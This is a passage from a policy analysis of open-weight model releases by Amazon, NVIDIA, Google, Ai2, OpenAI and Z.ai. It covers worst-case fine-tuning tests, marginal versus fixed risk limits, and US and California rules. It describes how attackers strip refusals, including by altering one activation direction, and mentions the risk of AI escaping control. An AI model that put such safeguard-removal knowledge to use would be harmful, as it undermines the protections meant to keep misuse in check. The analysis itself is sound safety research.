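| DeepSWE (programming) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 67.3 | 56.6 | 3.7 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command line) | 46.2 | 63.3 | 12.9 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 13.1 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 35.7 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 6.3 |
| FrontierML (machine learning) | 24.5 | 29.6 | 8.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 6.4 |
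| GDPval-AA (professional work) | 86.2 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 86.3 | 78.7 | 83.3 |

Amazon ran most of these tests itself and had an interest in the outcome, but the gap between Ergo and Nemotron is far too large to result from a few badly chosen settings. An independent leaderboard for automation tasks shows the same pattern, with scores of 70.0 for Ergo and 3.0 for Nemotron.

OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss was below High in cybersecurity doesn't show that Ergo is too. Most of gpt-oss's failures in the hacking tests came from poor work as an agent. Amazon designed Ergo to work well as an agent, and says the model explores a problem, checks its results and stops when the task is complete.

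The comparison with GPT-5.5 is more worrying. That hosted model had solved most of the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking tasks by May 2026, and Ergo beats it on all 12 of Amazon's benchmarks. Ergo may still be worse at hacking, since a model that programs well doesn't necessarily hack well. But these scores are reason enough to expect a hacking test of Ergo, preferably after fine-tuning.

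A better argument for Amazon is that Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were already public, so an attacker who wanted the strongest open model would probably not choose Ergo. Kimi leads on eight of the nine public benchmarks. Ergo leads on the ninth, a programming test, and on the three benchmarks that Amazon built itself. Artificial Analysis gives Kimi 47 points and Ergo 38.

Amazon's commercial case seems to conflict with this. Gupta reports that Matt Wood, chief AI and technology officer of Amazon's cloud division, said there was no competitive and viable American open-weight model. Both claims can be true. Many businesses avoid Chinese models for legal or political reasons that don't deter attackers, so a release can fill a large gap for customers while adding little to what criminals can already use.

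Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's model and chip teams, has said that Ergo is "not quite as good as the latest generation closed weight models". His remark is not an argument for skipping a test, and it would be a weak one because the developers of closed models can monitor their users and cut them off.

### NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra

Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion at a time. In its technical report, NVIDIA says the model's reinforcement learning covered safety, alongside reasoning, programming and work as an agent. The company also trained more than ten specialist models, each in a separate field, and used them to grade the main model's output.

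An attacker can undo safety training, so this is little evidence about the worst case. As with Ergo, it is unclear whether NVIDIA tested the model for help with weapons or hacking, or whether it removed the refusals first. METR's list shows that NVIDIA has a policy for assessing frontier risks, but not how NVIDIA applied it to this model.

NVIDIA is unusually open about other parts of its work. In the model card, it reports about 20 trillion tokens of training text, discloses all the datasets and says it has released major portions of the data. It also publishes detailed settings and software so others can repeat its ordinary benchmark tests.

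Nemotron's published data could help show how much an attacker gains by restoring filtered documents, which OpenAI's biology test left open. Researchers could search the data for hazardous material, or train copies of the model with and without that material. Attackers could make the same search to learn what the model lacks.

In NVIDIA's own comparison, Nemotron was much faster than three Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.5, and about equal to them in general ability. Artificial Analysis ranked it below DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. NVIDIA could reasonably have argued that its release added little to what people could already download, but it doesn't appear to have made that argument about dangerous abilities in particular.

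In Amazon's later results, Nemotron scored 0.0 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which makes it look nearly harmless as an agent. This is some reassurance about hacking, where a model must carry out long tasks by itself, but much less about biology, because a poor agent can still know a great deal that would help a novice. Nemotron trails Ergo by only 7.5 points on GDPval-AA, which suggests that its weakness is concentrated in long tasks, and gpt-oss's highest biology scores came from answering questions.

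NVIDIA also has a new responsibility for what happens after release because, as Stokel-Walker notes, it has bought Hugging Face. People use Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site, to share thousands of models with their safeguards removed. NVIDIA could make uncensored copies of Nemotron, Ergo and its rivals' models harder to find there, though people could still share the files elsewhere.

### Google's Gemma and Ai2's Olmo

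Google is the clearest example of a developer arguing that the risk was too small to matter. Its 2024 argument for the first Gemma models depended on their small size and on what else was available at the time, so Google has to make the argument again for each stronger Gemma.

By the time of Gemma 3, Google had added a direct test that asked the models questions about knowledge relevant to CBRN weapons. The Gemma 3 technical report, from March 2025, concludes that the models' knowledge was low but gives no scores. It doesn't describe removing the models' refusals or training them in these fields.

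The lack of a helpful-only version of Gemma 3 may not matter much for multiple-choice questions. Models seldom refuse them, and removing gpt-oss's refusals barely changed its score on OpenAI's multiple-choice biology test. If Gemma 3's wrong answers came from a lack of knowledge, its low score was a fair measure of that knowledge. But the score doesn't show what the model could do after training on specialist data or with a browser.

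Gemma 3 came out five months before gpt-oss, so it isn't evidence of whether Google adopted OpenAI's method. The evidence would have to come from later Gemma models, and it is not established that Google has fine-tuned any of them to test how harmful they could become.

Ai2 is smaller than the other three and has a different purpose. It publishes the training data and code for its Olmo models as well as the weights, so that researchers can study how a model learns. For Olmo 3, whose largest version has 32 billion parameters, it reported benchmarks of how the model responds to harmful prompts. These benchmarks tested the model as released, so they don't estimate how harmful an attacker could make it by fine-tuning.

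Ai2 has probably never run a worst-case test, and it doesn't seem to have published an argument for skipping it. It could make a strong argument, because its models are weaker than others and its budget is small.

### When a weaker model can skip the test

The argument from weakness is better than it first sounds. An attacker will use the most helpful model available, so a new model adds danger only if it ends up better than the existing ones after hostile training. Let b be a model's score on a dangerous task once its refusals are gone, and g the points it gains from further hostile training. The new model overtakes the old one only if

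b(new) + g(new) > b(old) + g(old)

which is the same as

g(new) − g(old) > b(old) − b(new).

To overtake the old model, the new model has to gain more from the training, and the difference has to be larger than its initial deficit. In OpenAI's internal biology tests, browsing and specialist data together added at most nine points to the helpful-only gpt-oss. A model that starts 20 points behind would need to gain at least 20 points to catch up, even if the old model gained nothing. Smaller models sometimes improve more, as the 14-billion-parameter model in *Pen-Strategist* did on hacking challenges, but closing a gap that large would be surprising.

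On this reasoning, a small developer can also estimate its model's absolute risk just by comparing the model with gpt-oss. If OpenAI was right that a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss is below High, a clearly weaker model should be below High too.

A comparison with gpt-oss must cover the specific dangerous field, because an average over many subjects can hide a strength in one. A general model that trails gpt-oss overall could still be ahead in virology if its developer had trained it on years of laboratory records. The developer must also remove both models' refusals first, or the comparison could rank them in the wrong order.

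Cost and convenience matter too, because a slightly weaker model that runs on a laptop could help people who couldn't run the stronger one. An attacker may also use the two models together.

The weaker-model argument works best for Olmo 3 and the early Gemma models, which are much smaller than gpt-oss. It works less well for Nemotron 3 Ultra, which outranked gpt-oss in general ability, so OpenAI's estimate can't be applied to it without a direct comparison in biology. For Ergo, the argument can show only that the model adds little to Kimi K3.1 Pro. Being a little weaker than Kimi doesn't show that Ergo is below any fixed limit unless someone has estimated the worst case for Kimi.

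### What the test would cost a small developer

OpenAI itself cited cost in its 2024 comment to the NTIA when it argued for exempting much cheaper models from such assessments. A full assessment that cost $1 million would add 1% to the cost of a $100 million model but double the cost of a $1 million one.

Much of the cost of OpenAI's experiment would be the same for a smaller model. To repeat it on a model a quarter the size, a non-profit would need just as many scientists and unpublished laboratory protocols, as well as a reinforcement learning system like the one OpenAI already had.

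Worst-case tests also create a security risk, because the developer has to build the kind of dangerous model an attacker might make, then guard or destroy it. OpenAI has a large security staff, but if a university group with a few rented servers lost control of such a model, the leak might do more harm than the test prevented.

A rule that made every developer pay these costs would probably hurt organisations like Ai2, while companies that can afford the test would carry on. Safety research would also suffer, because Ai2 publishes its training data, which lets outsiders study which documents give a model a dangerous ability. Most larger developers don't publish theirs.

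This is a good argument against asking Ai2 for OpenAI's full experiment. It is much weaker against a helpful-only test, which found most of what OpenAI's experiment found in biology. People stripped Ergo's safeguards within a day of its release, without Amazon's help and presumably without its budget. Computing is also a small part of the cost. If a developer asked a model 1,000 questions 16 times each and got 10,000-token answers, the output would cost $480 at Amazon's price for Ergo of $3 per million tokens, and less with a smaller model.

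Good private test questions are scarce, and so are people who can interpret the answers. SecureBio has both for biology and already tests models for large companies. If it or a government institute tested small developers' models at little or no charge, most of the argument that testing costs too much would no longer hold, and those developers would never need to build or store a model trained for weapons tasks.

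Amazon and NVIDIA have the money for worst-case fine-tuning tests, and neither appears to have claimed otherwise. Amazon already has staff who assess models against its three thresholds, and only Amazon had the Ergo weights until 1 December.

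## How an estimate becomes a decision that cannot be reversed

Until 1 December 2026, Amazon could have kept Ergo on its own computers. It no longer can, because other people have copies of the weights. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not add safeguards to gpt-oss or revoke access once the weights were out. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open release one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never reverse that. Tse, Galeev and their colleagues work for Concordia AI, which specialises in AI safety, and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models.

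### Why testing matters more before an open release

Suppose a model would bring its users 10 units of benefit a month for two years, until better models replaced it. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous and would also do 100 units of harm a month. A developer that hosts the model would discover the danger after one month and withdraw it, but a developer that had published the weights could not withdraw them, so the harm would last all 24 months. Either developer can first spend a month testing the model and cancel the launch if it turns out to be dangerous. Assume for now that the test is always right.

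| Choice | If safe (90%) | If dangerous (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host at once | 240 | −90 | 207 |
| Test, then host | 230 | 0 | 207 |
| Publish at once | 240 | −2,160 | 0 |
| Test, then publish | 230 | 0 | 207 |

With these invented numbers, publishing immediately is worth nothing on average, because a small chance of a very large loss cancels out the likely benefit. The test is worth 207 units to the developer that wants to publish, but nothing to the one that hosts the model, which could learn the same thing with the same average loss by launching the model and watching it for a month.

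Mistakes in the test also matter more when the release is open. If the test misses one dangerous model in five, the average for testing and then hosting falls by about 2 units, while the average for testing and then publishing falls by 41. An underestimate that a company could tolerate when hosting a model may therefore be unacceptable before an open release.

By the same reasoning, waiting for more evidence is worthwhile up to a point. In the example, each month of delay loses an average of 9 units of benefit. If each month of further study would catch half of the dangerous models still undetected, the first month would save about 22 units and the second about 10. The third would save only 5, less than the delay would lose, so the developer should publish after two months.

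Hosting a model is less safe in practice than the example suggests. A company may not notice a careful user who is planning an attack, and if an attack in the first month starts a pandemic, withdrawing the model won't end it. Hosting is better at limiting harm that builds up over time, such as a rising number of break-ins, than at preventing a single catastrophe.

The example also understates the value of open weights, because it assumes that hosted and published models provide the same benefits. If people get 12 units a month from a published model instead of 10, testing and then publishing is worth 248 units and becomes the best choice.

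### What people lose while a developer waits

Some users can't use a hosted model. Tse and colleagues mention organisations whose sensitive data has to stay on their premises, people in places without reliable internet access, and speakers of languages that commercial developers neglect. These users have to wait for the weights or make do with an older open model.

A delay can matter to defenders against hacking within days. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had used an open model, GLM-5.2, to investigate a break-in after American hosted models refused to help. Z.ai also says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, but this is a weaker argument for publishing weights because Z.ai could find those flaws by running the models itself. The Hugging Face example is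 stronger, though a hosting company could have solved the same problem by giving vetted investigators a version that refuses less.

If a model's weights are withheld, researchers lose access to its internal workings. Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned how shallow refusals are only because they could study open weights. They found, for example, that altering a single direction in a model's internal activity can remove refusals. Older open models are enough for some of this work, but studying the newest abilities requires the newest weights, or at least supervised access to them.

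A developer can reduce all these losses by hosting the model while gathering evidence, because users then give up only what a hosted model can't offer. This is the main attraction of staged release, which Thinking Machines proposes. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly recommends a tiered approach in which developers share capable models under suitable conditions and restrict or withhold them when the threat of misuse is credible.

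### What a fixed limit requires

Under a fixed limit on absolute risk, the developer publishes the weights only if the worst-case estimate is below the limit. This works only if someone knows where the limit is and the estimate is a true upper bound.

Setting the limit is difficult because nobody knows how many deaths correspond to a given score on a test of laboratory knowledge. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) notes that catastrophes are rare, depend on circumstances and leave little data. Developers therefore define their limits by test scores or by descriptions of what a model can do. OpenAI has not disclosed most of its limits, so outsiders can't check how far below them gpt-oss was.

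Tse and colleagues argue that the limit should be lower for open weights than for a hosted model, because everyone from casual users to well-funded teams gets the model at once and nobody can revoke their access. They would also base the limit partly on how well society can withstand an attack. For example, if DNA suppliers began screening every order, a model that was too dangerous to publish last year might be acceptable now. Better defenses are a good reason to raise the limit, but a rival's release is not, because it makes nobody safer.

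The second requirement is even harder to meet. A fine-tuning experiment shows what one team achieved, so it gives only a lower bound on the worst case. A careful developer would add a margin for what a better team might do. With a limit of 60 and an estimate of 55, the five-point margin looks sufficient if further training seldom adds more than two points, but not if it sometimes adds eight.

The GLM models show how much further training can add. According to *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai's Hugging Face page for the model, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from further training. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploiting software flaws. Z.ai writes that hacking ability developed faster than it had expected and calls this ability emergent, although Axios reported that the company had deliberately let the model practise cyber tasks.

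GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another team with similar skills and resources might have achieved much of the same gain from them. If someone had tested GLM-5.2 by training it briefly on a few hundred puzzles, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, their estimate of that gain could have been far too low. Few attackers have Z.ai's expertise or computing power, but rival developers do, and they can publish the models they make.

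### What a marginal rule permits

Marginal risk is easier to measure because a developer can run the same tests on its own model and a rival's. Williams and colleagues consider the approach generally sensible, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) prefers it for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. It also says developers should state the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

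The result depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. OpenAI's High level in biology measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, so it is also a marginal measure, but with a fixed baseline. In practice, the two rules differ mostly in whether the baseline moves.

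A moving baseline can let danger increase with each release. The table applies both rules to the earlier example, in which the fixed limit is 60 points and the best open model scores 50. The marginal rule allows each release to add at most 3 points.

| Release | Best open model before | New model | Marginal rule | Fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 53 | Publish | Publish |
| Second | 53 | 56 | Publish | Publish |
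| Third | 56 | 59 | Publish | Publish |
| Fourth | 59 | 62 | Publish | Withhold |

Four different companies could make these releases, each following the marginal rule exactly. No single release adds more than 3 points, but together they add 12. The first three are acceptable under both rules, but the marginal rule also allows the fourth and would allow a fifth at 65.

Measurement errors make this worse. If each company underestimates its own model by two points, each release actually adds five points, and the third already reaches 65. No one could enforce a three-point rule with tests like OpenAI's either, because one pass through its 108 laboratory questions has a margin of error of about eight points.

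Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the model stays in the baseline permanently, so any rise it causes cannot be reversed. A dangerous hosted model can also raise the baseline, but the baseline can fall again if the company withdraws the model or improves its safeguards.

Wallace and colleagues warned that such a series of releases could reach High or Critical levels without a clear jump. But they also gave the comparison with existing models more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do so little after publishing a model's weights. That seems at least as good a reason to emphasize a firm limit set before release, since the developer can't correct a mistake later.

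The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also warns that many small additions to risk could inadvertently lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that the rise in risk might go undetected when baselines shift. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would not let developers justify an open release by comparing it with their own previous release, a practice it calls a slippery slope.

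### How the baseline moved while OpenAI was testing

OpenAI's comparison shows how quickly a baseline can change. Partway through the tests, OpenAI added Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking to a comparison that already included DeepSeek R1, and it attributed its finding on marginal risk in biology to the two new models.

The published scores suggest a smaller change than that statement implies. On the tacit-knowledge test, the arrival of Kimi K2 cut the fine-tuned gpt-oss's lead over the best rival from 7.0 points to 1.1. On the long-form questions DeepSeek was already ahead. On the two tests of laboratory troubleshooting neither newcomer beat DeepSeek, so gpt-oss kept its leads of 4.4 and 7.3 points. The case for a small marginal risk therefore became stronger on one test out of four. (OpenAI had not fine-tuned the rivals, which probably made all these leads look larger than they were.)

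Once Kimi K2 was public, publishing gpt-oss became easier to justify, even though gpt-oss itself had not changed. This is the correct result under a marginal rule, because Kimi K2 would be available whatever OpenAI decided. But the rule also gives a developer whose model's safety is in doubt an incentive to wait for a rival to publish first.

### The case that withholding achieves little

An attacker needs only one good model. If an equally capable one is already public, a developer that keeps its own weights private barely hinders the attacker and deprives users of its model.

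Even when a developer withholds a model, others may soon match its abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding software flaws, to a small group of organisations. *Model Panic*, from R Street, an American think tank that favours free markets, reports that within weeks two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, achieved comparable results with older open-weight models. Those firms had expert staff and knew from Anthropic's announcement that there were flaws to find, so their success doesn't show that an amateur could have done the same, though skilled attackers have the same advantages.

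Open models lag closed ones by four to seven months at hacking, so a leading developer can expect to gain roughly that much time by keeping its best model closed. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, worries about leaving open-weight models to China and wants the United States to make safer ones a national priority.

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Unlike the argument from rivals, this political argument doesn't become weaker when a model is the best available, and if anything it becomes stronger.

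Several months can be valuable, however. Defenders can repair a great deal of software in half a year if they get early access to the model that finds the flaws. How far open models lag also depends partly on developers' own decisions, because the lag would be longer if fewer developers published strong models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how each company can behave recklessly in part because it expects its competitors to.

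If an equal model is already public, a new release brings little benefit as well as little danger, since most users can download the existing one. A developer that counts only the marginal harm of a release can't fairly claim its full benefits. Amazon's Ergo may bring more benefit than most such releases, since some American businesses won't use the Chinese models that match it.

Finally, two models with equal scores may not be equally useful to an attacker. According to Williams and colleagues, a company can drop its safeguards without adding to the risk of misuse only if the attacker knows that the rival model is dangerous, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing by using both models together. They doubt that these conditions usually hold. A famous company's model may reach people who had never heard of the rival, and two models with different strengths can do more together than either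 could alone.

### The case that small additions accumulate

The post *Marginal risk is BS* compares AI developers to laboratories that modify dangerous viruses. Its example is a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic, or about 11% a year. Few people would let the laboratory continue just because others were equally careless.

The laboratory comparison fits accidents better than deliberate misuse. A second careless laboratory would nearly double the yearly risk, to 21%, because either one could have an accident, but a second open model adds much less because the same attackers would choose between the two. Williams and colleagues make a similar distinction, arguing that each additional model prone to escaping human control adds to the total risk.

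Their comparison with asbestos fits misuse better. A worker falls ill after working at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two of them would have been enough to cause the illness. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at that mine. Some courts would still hold every owner liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a harm they all contributed to.

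Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, estimated that releasing open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average. Most of that comes from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people. Greenblatt thought that such models would raise the yearly chance of one by somewhat more than 0.1%. An increase of exactly 0.1% would give only 30,000 deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33%, or an allowance for deadlier pandemics and other attacks.

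The estimate is very uncertain, as Greenblatt stresses, and depends heavily on how many fairly competent people would attempt such an attack. In a reply, Vasco Grilo calculated that the estimated deaths would add about 4% to the average yearly deaths from epidemics, though 100,000 deaths are just as serious even if other diseases kill more people.

At $1 million to $10 million per life, the yearly damage would be $100 billion to $1 trillion. Greenblatt doubted that the ordinary benefits of open weights, beyond those of a hosted model, could be that large.

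Greenblatt nevertheless concluded that publishing such models would probably do more good than harm, because outside researchers could use them to reduce the risk of AI escaping human control. Greenblatt put that risk at roughly 30%. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 0.0012% chance of everyone dying amounts to about 100,000 expected deaths. If a year of open access lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.0012 percentage points, it would on average prevent more deaths than it caused.

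But nobody can measure an effect that small, and it could easily be the opposite, since open weights also help people build more powerful AI. Greenblatt did not recommend publishing such models, and called doing so a unilateral and aggressive act for a company. Greenblatt expected open weights to become harmful on balance once models could greatly speed up AI research or the development of new biological weapons.

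The figure of 100,000 also compares a world with such open models to one without them, where hosted models have good safeguards. It therefore applies to the first release that crosses the threshold, and most of it would not apply to a second, similar release. It doesn't apply to gpt-oss if OpenAI was right to place that model below High.

The two cases are strongest for different developers, so they conflict less than they seem to. In the ratchet example, the company with the 62-point model would be the first to openly release a model over the limit, and the fixed limit should stop it. A later company with another 62-point model can reasonably argue that keeping it private would achieve little. But any company would rather be the later one, and when tests are noisy, several can believe they are in that position.

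### When the estimate exceeds the limit

Tse and colleagues recommend suspending the release if a model crosses one of their red lines, then assessing it again. This is reasonable because tests can also overstate danger, as an early version of ProtocolQA did. But a company that wants to release its model will look harder for mistakes in a result that blocks the release than in one that allows it. The company should decide before the test what would justify a second assessment and who outside the company will check it.

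More refusal training would not lower the estimate, because the test removes refusals anyway, but taking dangerous knowledge out of the training data might. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good* describes an experiment in which researchers filtered material related to biological weapons out of the training data for language models of 6.9 billion parameters. The models did little better than chance on questions about that subject, and they still scored well below an unfiltered model after further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

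This was a small model, and it could still use dangerous information that someone gave it, for example through a search tool. OpenAI's own filtering made little measurable difference to gpt-oss. Timing is also a problem, because the developer has to filter the data before the most expensive part of training. If it runs the worst-case test only on the finished model, a bad result may mean starting training again. Running a rough version of the test on an early copy of the model would give the developer a chance to change course at lower cost.

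The developer can also host the model, publish a weaker one, or let vetted researchers work with the weights under supervision. If it wants to publish the model later, once defences have improved, it will have to repeat the test, because training methods will also have improved.

The right response is less clear when a rival has already crossed the limit. According to Williams and colleagues, at least six companies' safety rules refer to the risk their models add relative to competitors' models. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High model without comparable ones, but only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. That last condition makes sense for a hosted model, but if the rival has published its weights, it's hard to see how OpenAI could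 publish the weights of an equally dangerous model and still be more protective.

### Whether a test has ever stopped a release

No developer appears to have publicly cancelled an open release because of a worst-case fine-tuning test. OpenAI released its model after the full experiment it described, and Thinking Machines released its own after a more limited one.

The nearest case is GLM-5.3. In August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would delay releasing the model's weights for two weeks, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. The model had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai gave selected security partners access in the meantime. It acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the weights, and then published them.

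A capability result did lead Z.ai to delay a release, but only by two weeks. The result seems to have come from testing the model's ordinary abilities, not from hostile fine-tuning. Two weeks is enough to repair some of the flaws that the partners found, but it is far shorter than the gap of four to seven months between open and closed models. Z.ai fixed the length of the delay in advance, which suggests that it did not expect the tests to stop the release. In late September Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, argued that GLM-5.3 posed a major cyberattack risk because anyone could download and modify it, according to *Media Monitor*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* concluded that the episode had lent credibility to both sides of the debate.

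OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared misuse, as Axios recalled, and published it later that year, long before anyone had developed malicious fine-tuning as a test. Meta has kept Muse Wonder closed, citing security and performance, but has not pointed to a test result as the reason.

The lack of any reported cancelled release is weak evidence that the tests don't affect release decisions. Very few developers have described running one, and the models they tested may have been safe enough to publish. A company that cancelled a release would also have little reason to announce that it had built a dangerous model. Developers could show whether the test affects their own decisions by stating, before they run it, what score would lead them to keep the weights private.

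## What laws and official guidance ask of open-weight developers

No law or official guidance explicitly requires an American developer to run a worst-case fine-tuning test before publishing a model's weights. The European Union comes closest to requiring one, and the most detailed advice is in a nonbinding US government draft. California's law can make a company's own promise to run such a test legally binding, but only for models above a size threshold that gpt-oss did not reach.

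### Federal policy in the United States

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages open-weight models and leaves the decision to publish to the developer. It also gave CAISI the job of evaluating frontier models for national-security risks, according to MeriTalk's *NIST seeks industry to host AI models for national security reviews*. The plan is a statement of policy and places no duties on companies, so it doesn't require them to submit a model or to test a modified copy of one.

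The government moved closer to testing before release with Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026. The order gave three agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. A model that passes a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of early access. The order disclaims any authority to require licences or advance approval, according to Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*.

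The White House finished its voluntary AI testing framework at the start of August but had not disclosed the document, the metrics or a start date, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that American open-weight models would be exempt. About a week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), citing WIRED, reported that officials were preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and it is unclear whether officials made the change.

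The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds, because testing before release matters most when nobody can undo the release. Even if the framework now includes open models, it covers only hacking, so it would add nothing in biology, where gpt-oss came closest to OpenAI's limit. Outsiders also can't tell whether government testers fine-tune the models they receive.

Companies may be under more pressure to comply than the word "voluntary" suggests. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai, quotes a Georgetown University analyst who calls the arrangement a soft compliance system that companies can't really refuse. The article also reports that an export-control directive forced Anthropic to take two hosted models offline in June. A similar order could stop a company from publishing weights, but only if it came before the release.

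### NIST's draft guidance on misuse

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), or NIST AI 800-1, comes much closer to describing a worst-case test. It is a second draft of voluntary guidelines. The institute, part of NIST, has since become CAISI. NIST took comments on the draft until 15 March 2025 and appears not to have published a final version. According to a March 2026 note added to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024), the project was still active in August 2025.

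The draft is aimed mainly at the original developers of models with at least tens of billions of parameters. It covers models that have dangerous abilities and models that someone could easily modify to have them, even if the developer has added safeguards.

Developers should maximise a model's score on dangerous tasks by adjusting prompts, improving the software around the model, fine-tuning it or using other means. When they interpret the results, they should allow for attackers who could put in more effort or resources than the testers did. When they test safeguards, they should consider every level of access an attacker might have, up to possession of the weights, and consider testing the model with no safeguards. They can make up for a weaker test team by making its task easier, for instance by dividing it into parts.

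A developer that followed all of this advice would do most of what OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But fine-tuning is only one of the listed options, so a developer could claim to have followed the advice after just improving its prompts.

An appendix on chemical and biological threats suggests three types of attacker outside governments: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. It doesn't specify a budget for any of them. The profiles also differ from OpenAI's assumed attacker, whose main strengths were money and skill in machine learning rather than biology. However, the appendix lists fine-tuning on private data among the abilities an attacker might have.

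The draft applies to marginal risk, measured against a baseline that includes existing AI models. The software trade group SIIA (2024) had argued for this approach, quoting the NTIA's concern that rules for open models not be unduly stricter than those for systems with a similar balance of benefits and risks. For developers with limited resources, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests comparing a new model with one whose risks are better understood. In its example, a developer concludes that the risk is manageable because its model scores much lower than the comparison model on laboratory troubleshooting. The developer doesn't fine-tune either model first, so the comparison could miss a model that fine-tuning would improve unusually fast.

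The draft also suggests leaving a margin of safety between the risk a developer estimates and the risk it expects in the real world, partly because attackers keep learning after a release. It recommends a larger margin for harms that are more severe or less certain, and recommends that developers consider offering a model through a hosted service before publishing its weights. Developers decide how large the margin should be and how long to wait.

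CAISI's later work has not filled these gaps. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces another draft, AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmarks rather than decisions to publish weights. CAISI has evaluated Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. In July it worked with the UK's AI Security Institute on NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which included a test of whether models could turn a given software flaw into a working attack. These evaluations help show what attackers can already get, but they don't give American developers a test to pass before release.

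### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, apply safeguards and use outside evaluators. By the time they deploy a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, which can be part of a model card. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

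The law defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights counts as deployment. It doesn't require tests of a modified model, and it mentions fine-tuning only to explain how to count the computing that the developer itself has used.

The law also limits one common argument about marginal risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer can't use this exclusion merely because a rival's open model would give the same answer.

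The duty to follow a published framework could matter more than anything else in the law. Meta promised in April to train a model in dangerous fields before publishing its weights. If the document containing that promise is Meta's framework under the law, and the model is large enough, skipping the training could be a violation. OpenAI's framework mentions fine-tuning only as an example, so fine-tuning would be harder to enforce there. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. They can also revise a framework, as long as they publish the change and a justification.

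#### Which models are large enough

gpt-oss-120b falls well below California's threshold. Its training took 2.1 million processor-hours. Even if every processor had carried out 2 × 10^15 operations a second without a pause, the total would be about 1.5 × 10^25, less than a sixth of the threshold.

For newer models, a common rule of thumb gives a rough estimate of the computing used in the first round of training:

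operations ≈ 6 × parameters used at a time × tokens of training text

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra uses 55 billion parameters for each token and trained on about 20 trillion tokens, which comes to about 6.6 × 10^24 operations. Amazon's Ergo also uses 55 billion parameters for each token, and would need to train on about 300 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. Reinforcement learning adds to these totals, and developers seldom publish the full figure, so it isn't certain that either model is exempt. The threshold measures training computation rather than danger, and many recent open-weight models need less computation because they use only a small share of their parameters for each token.

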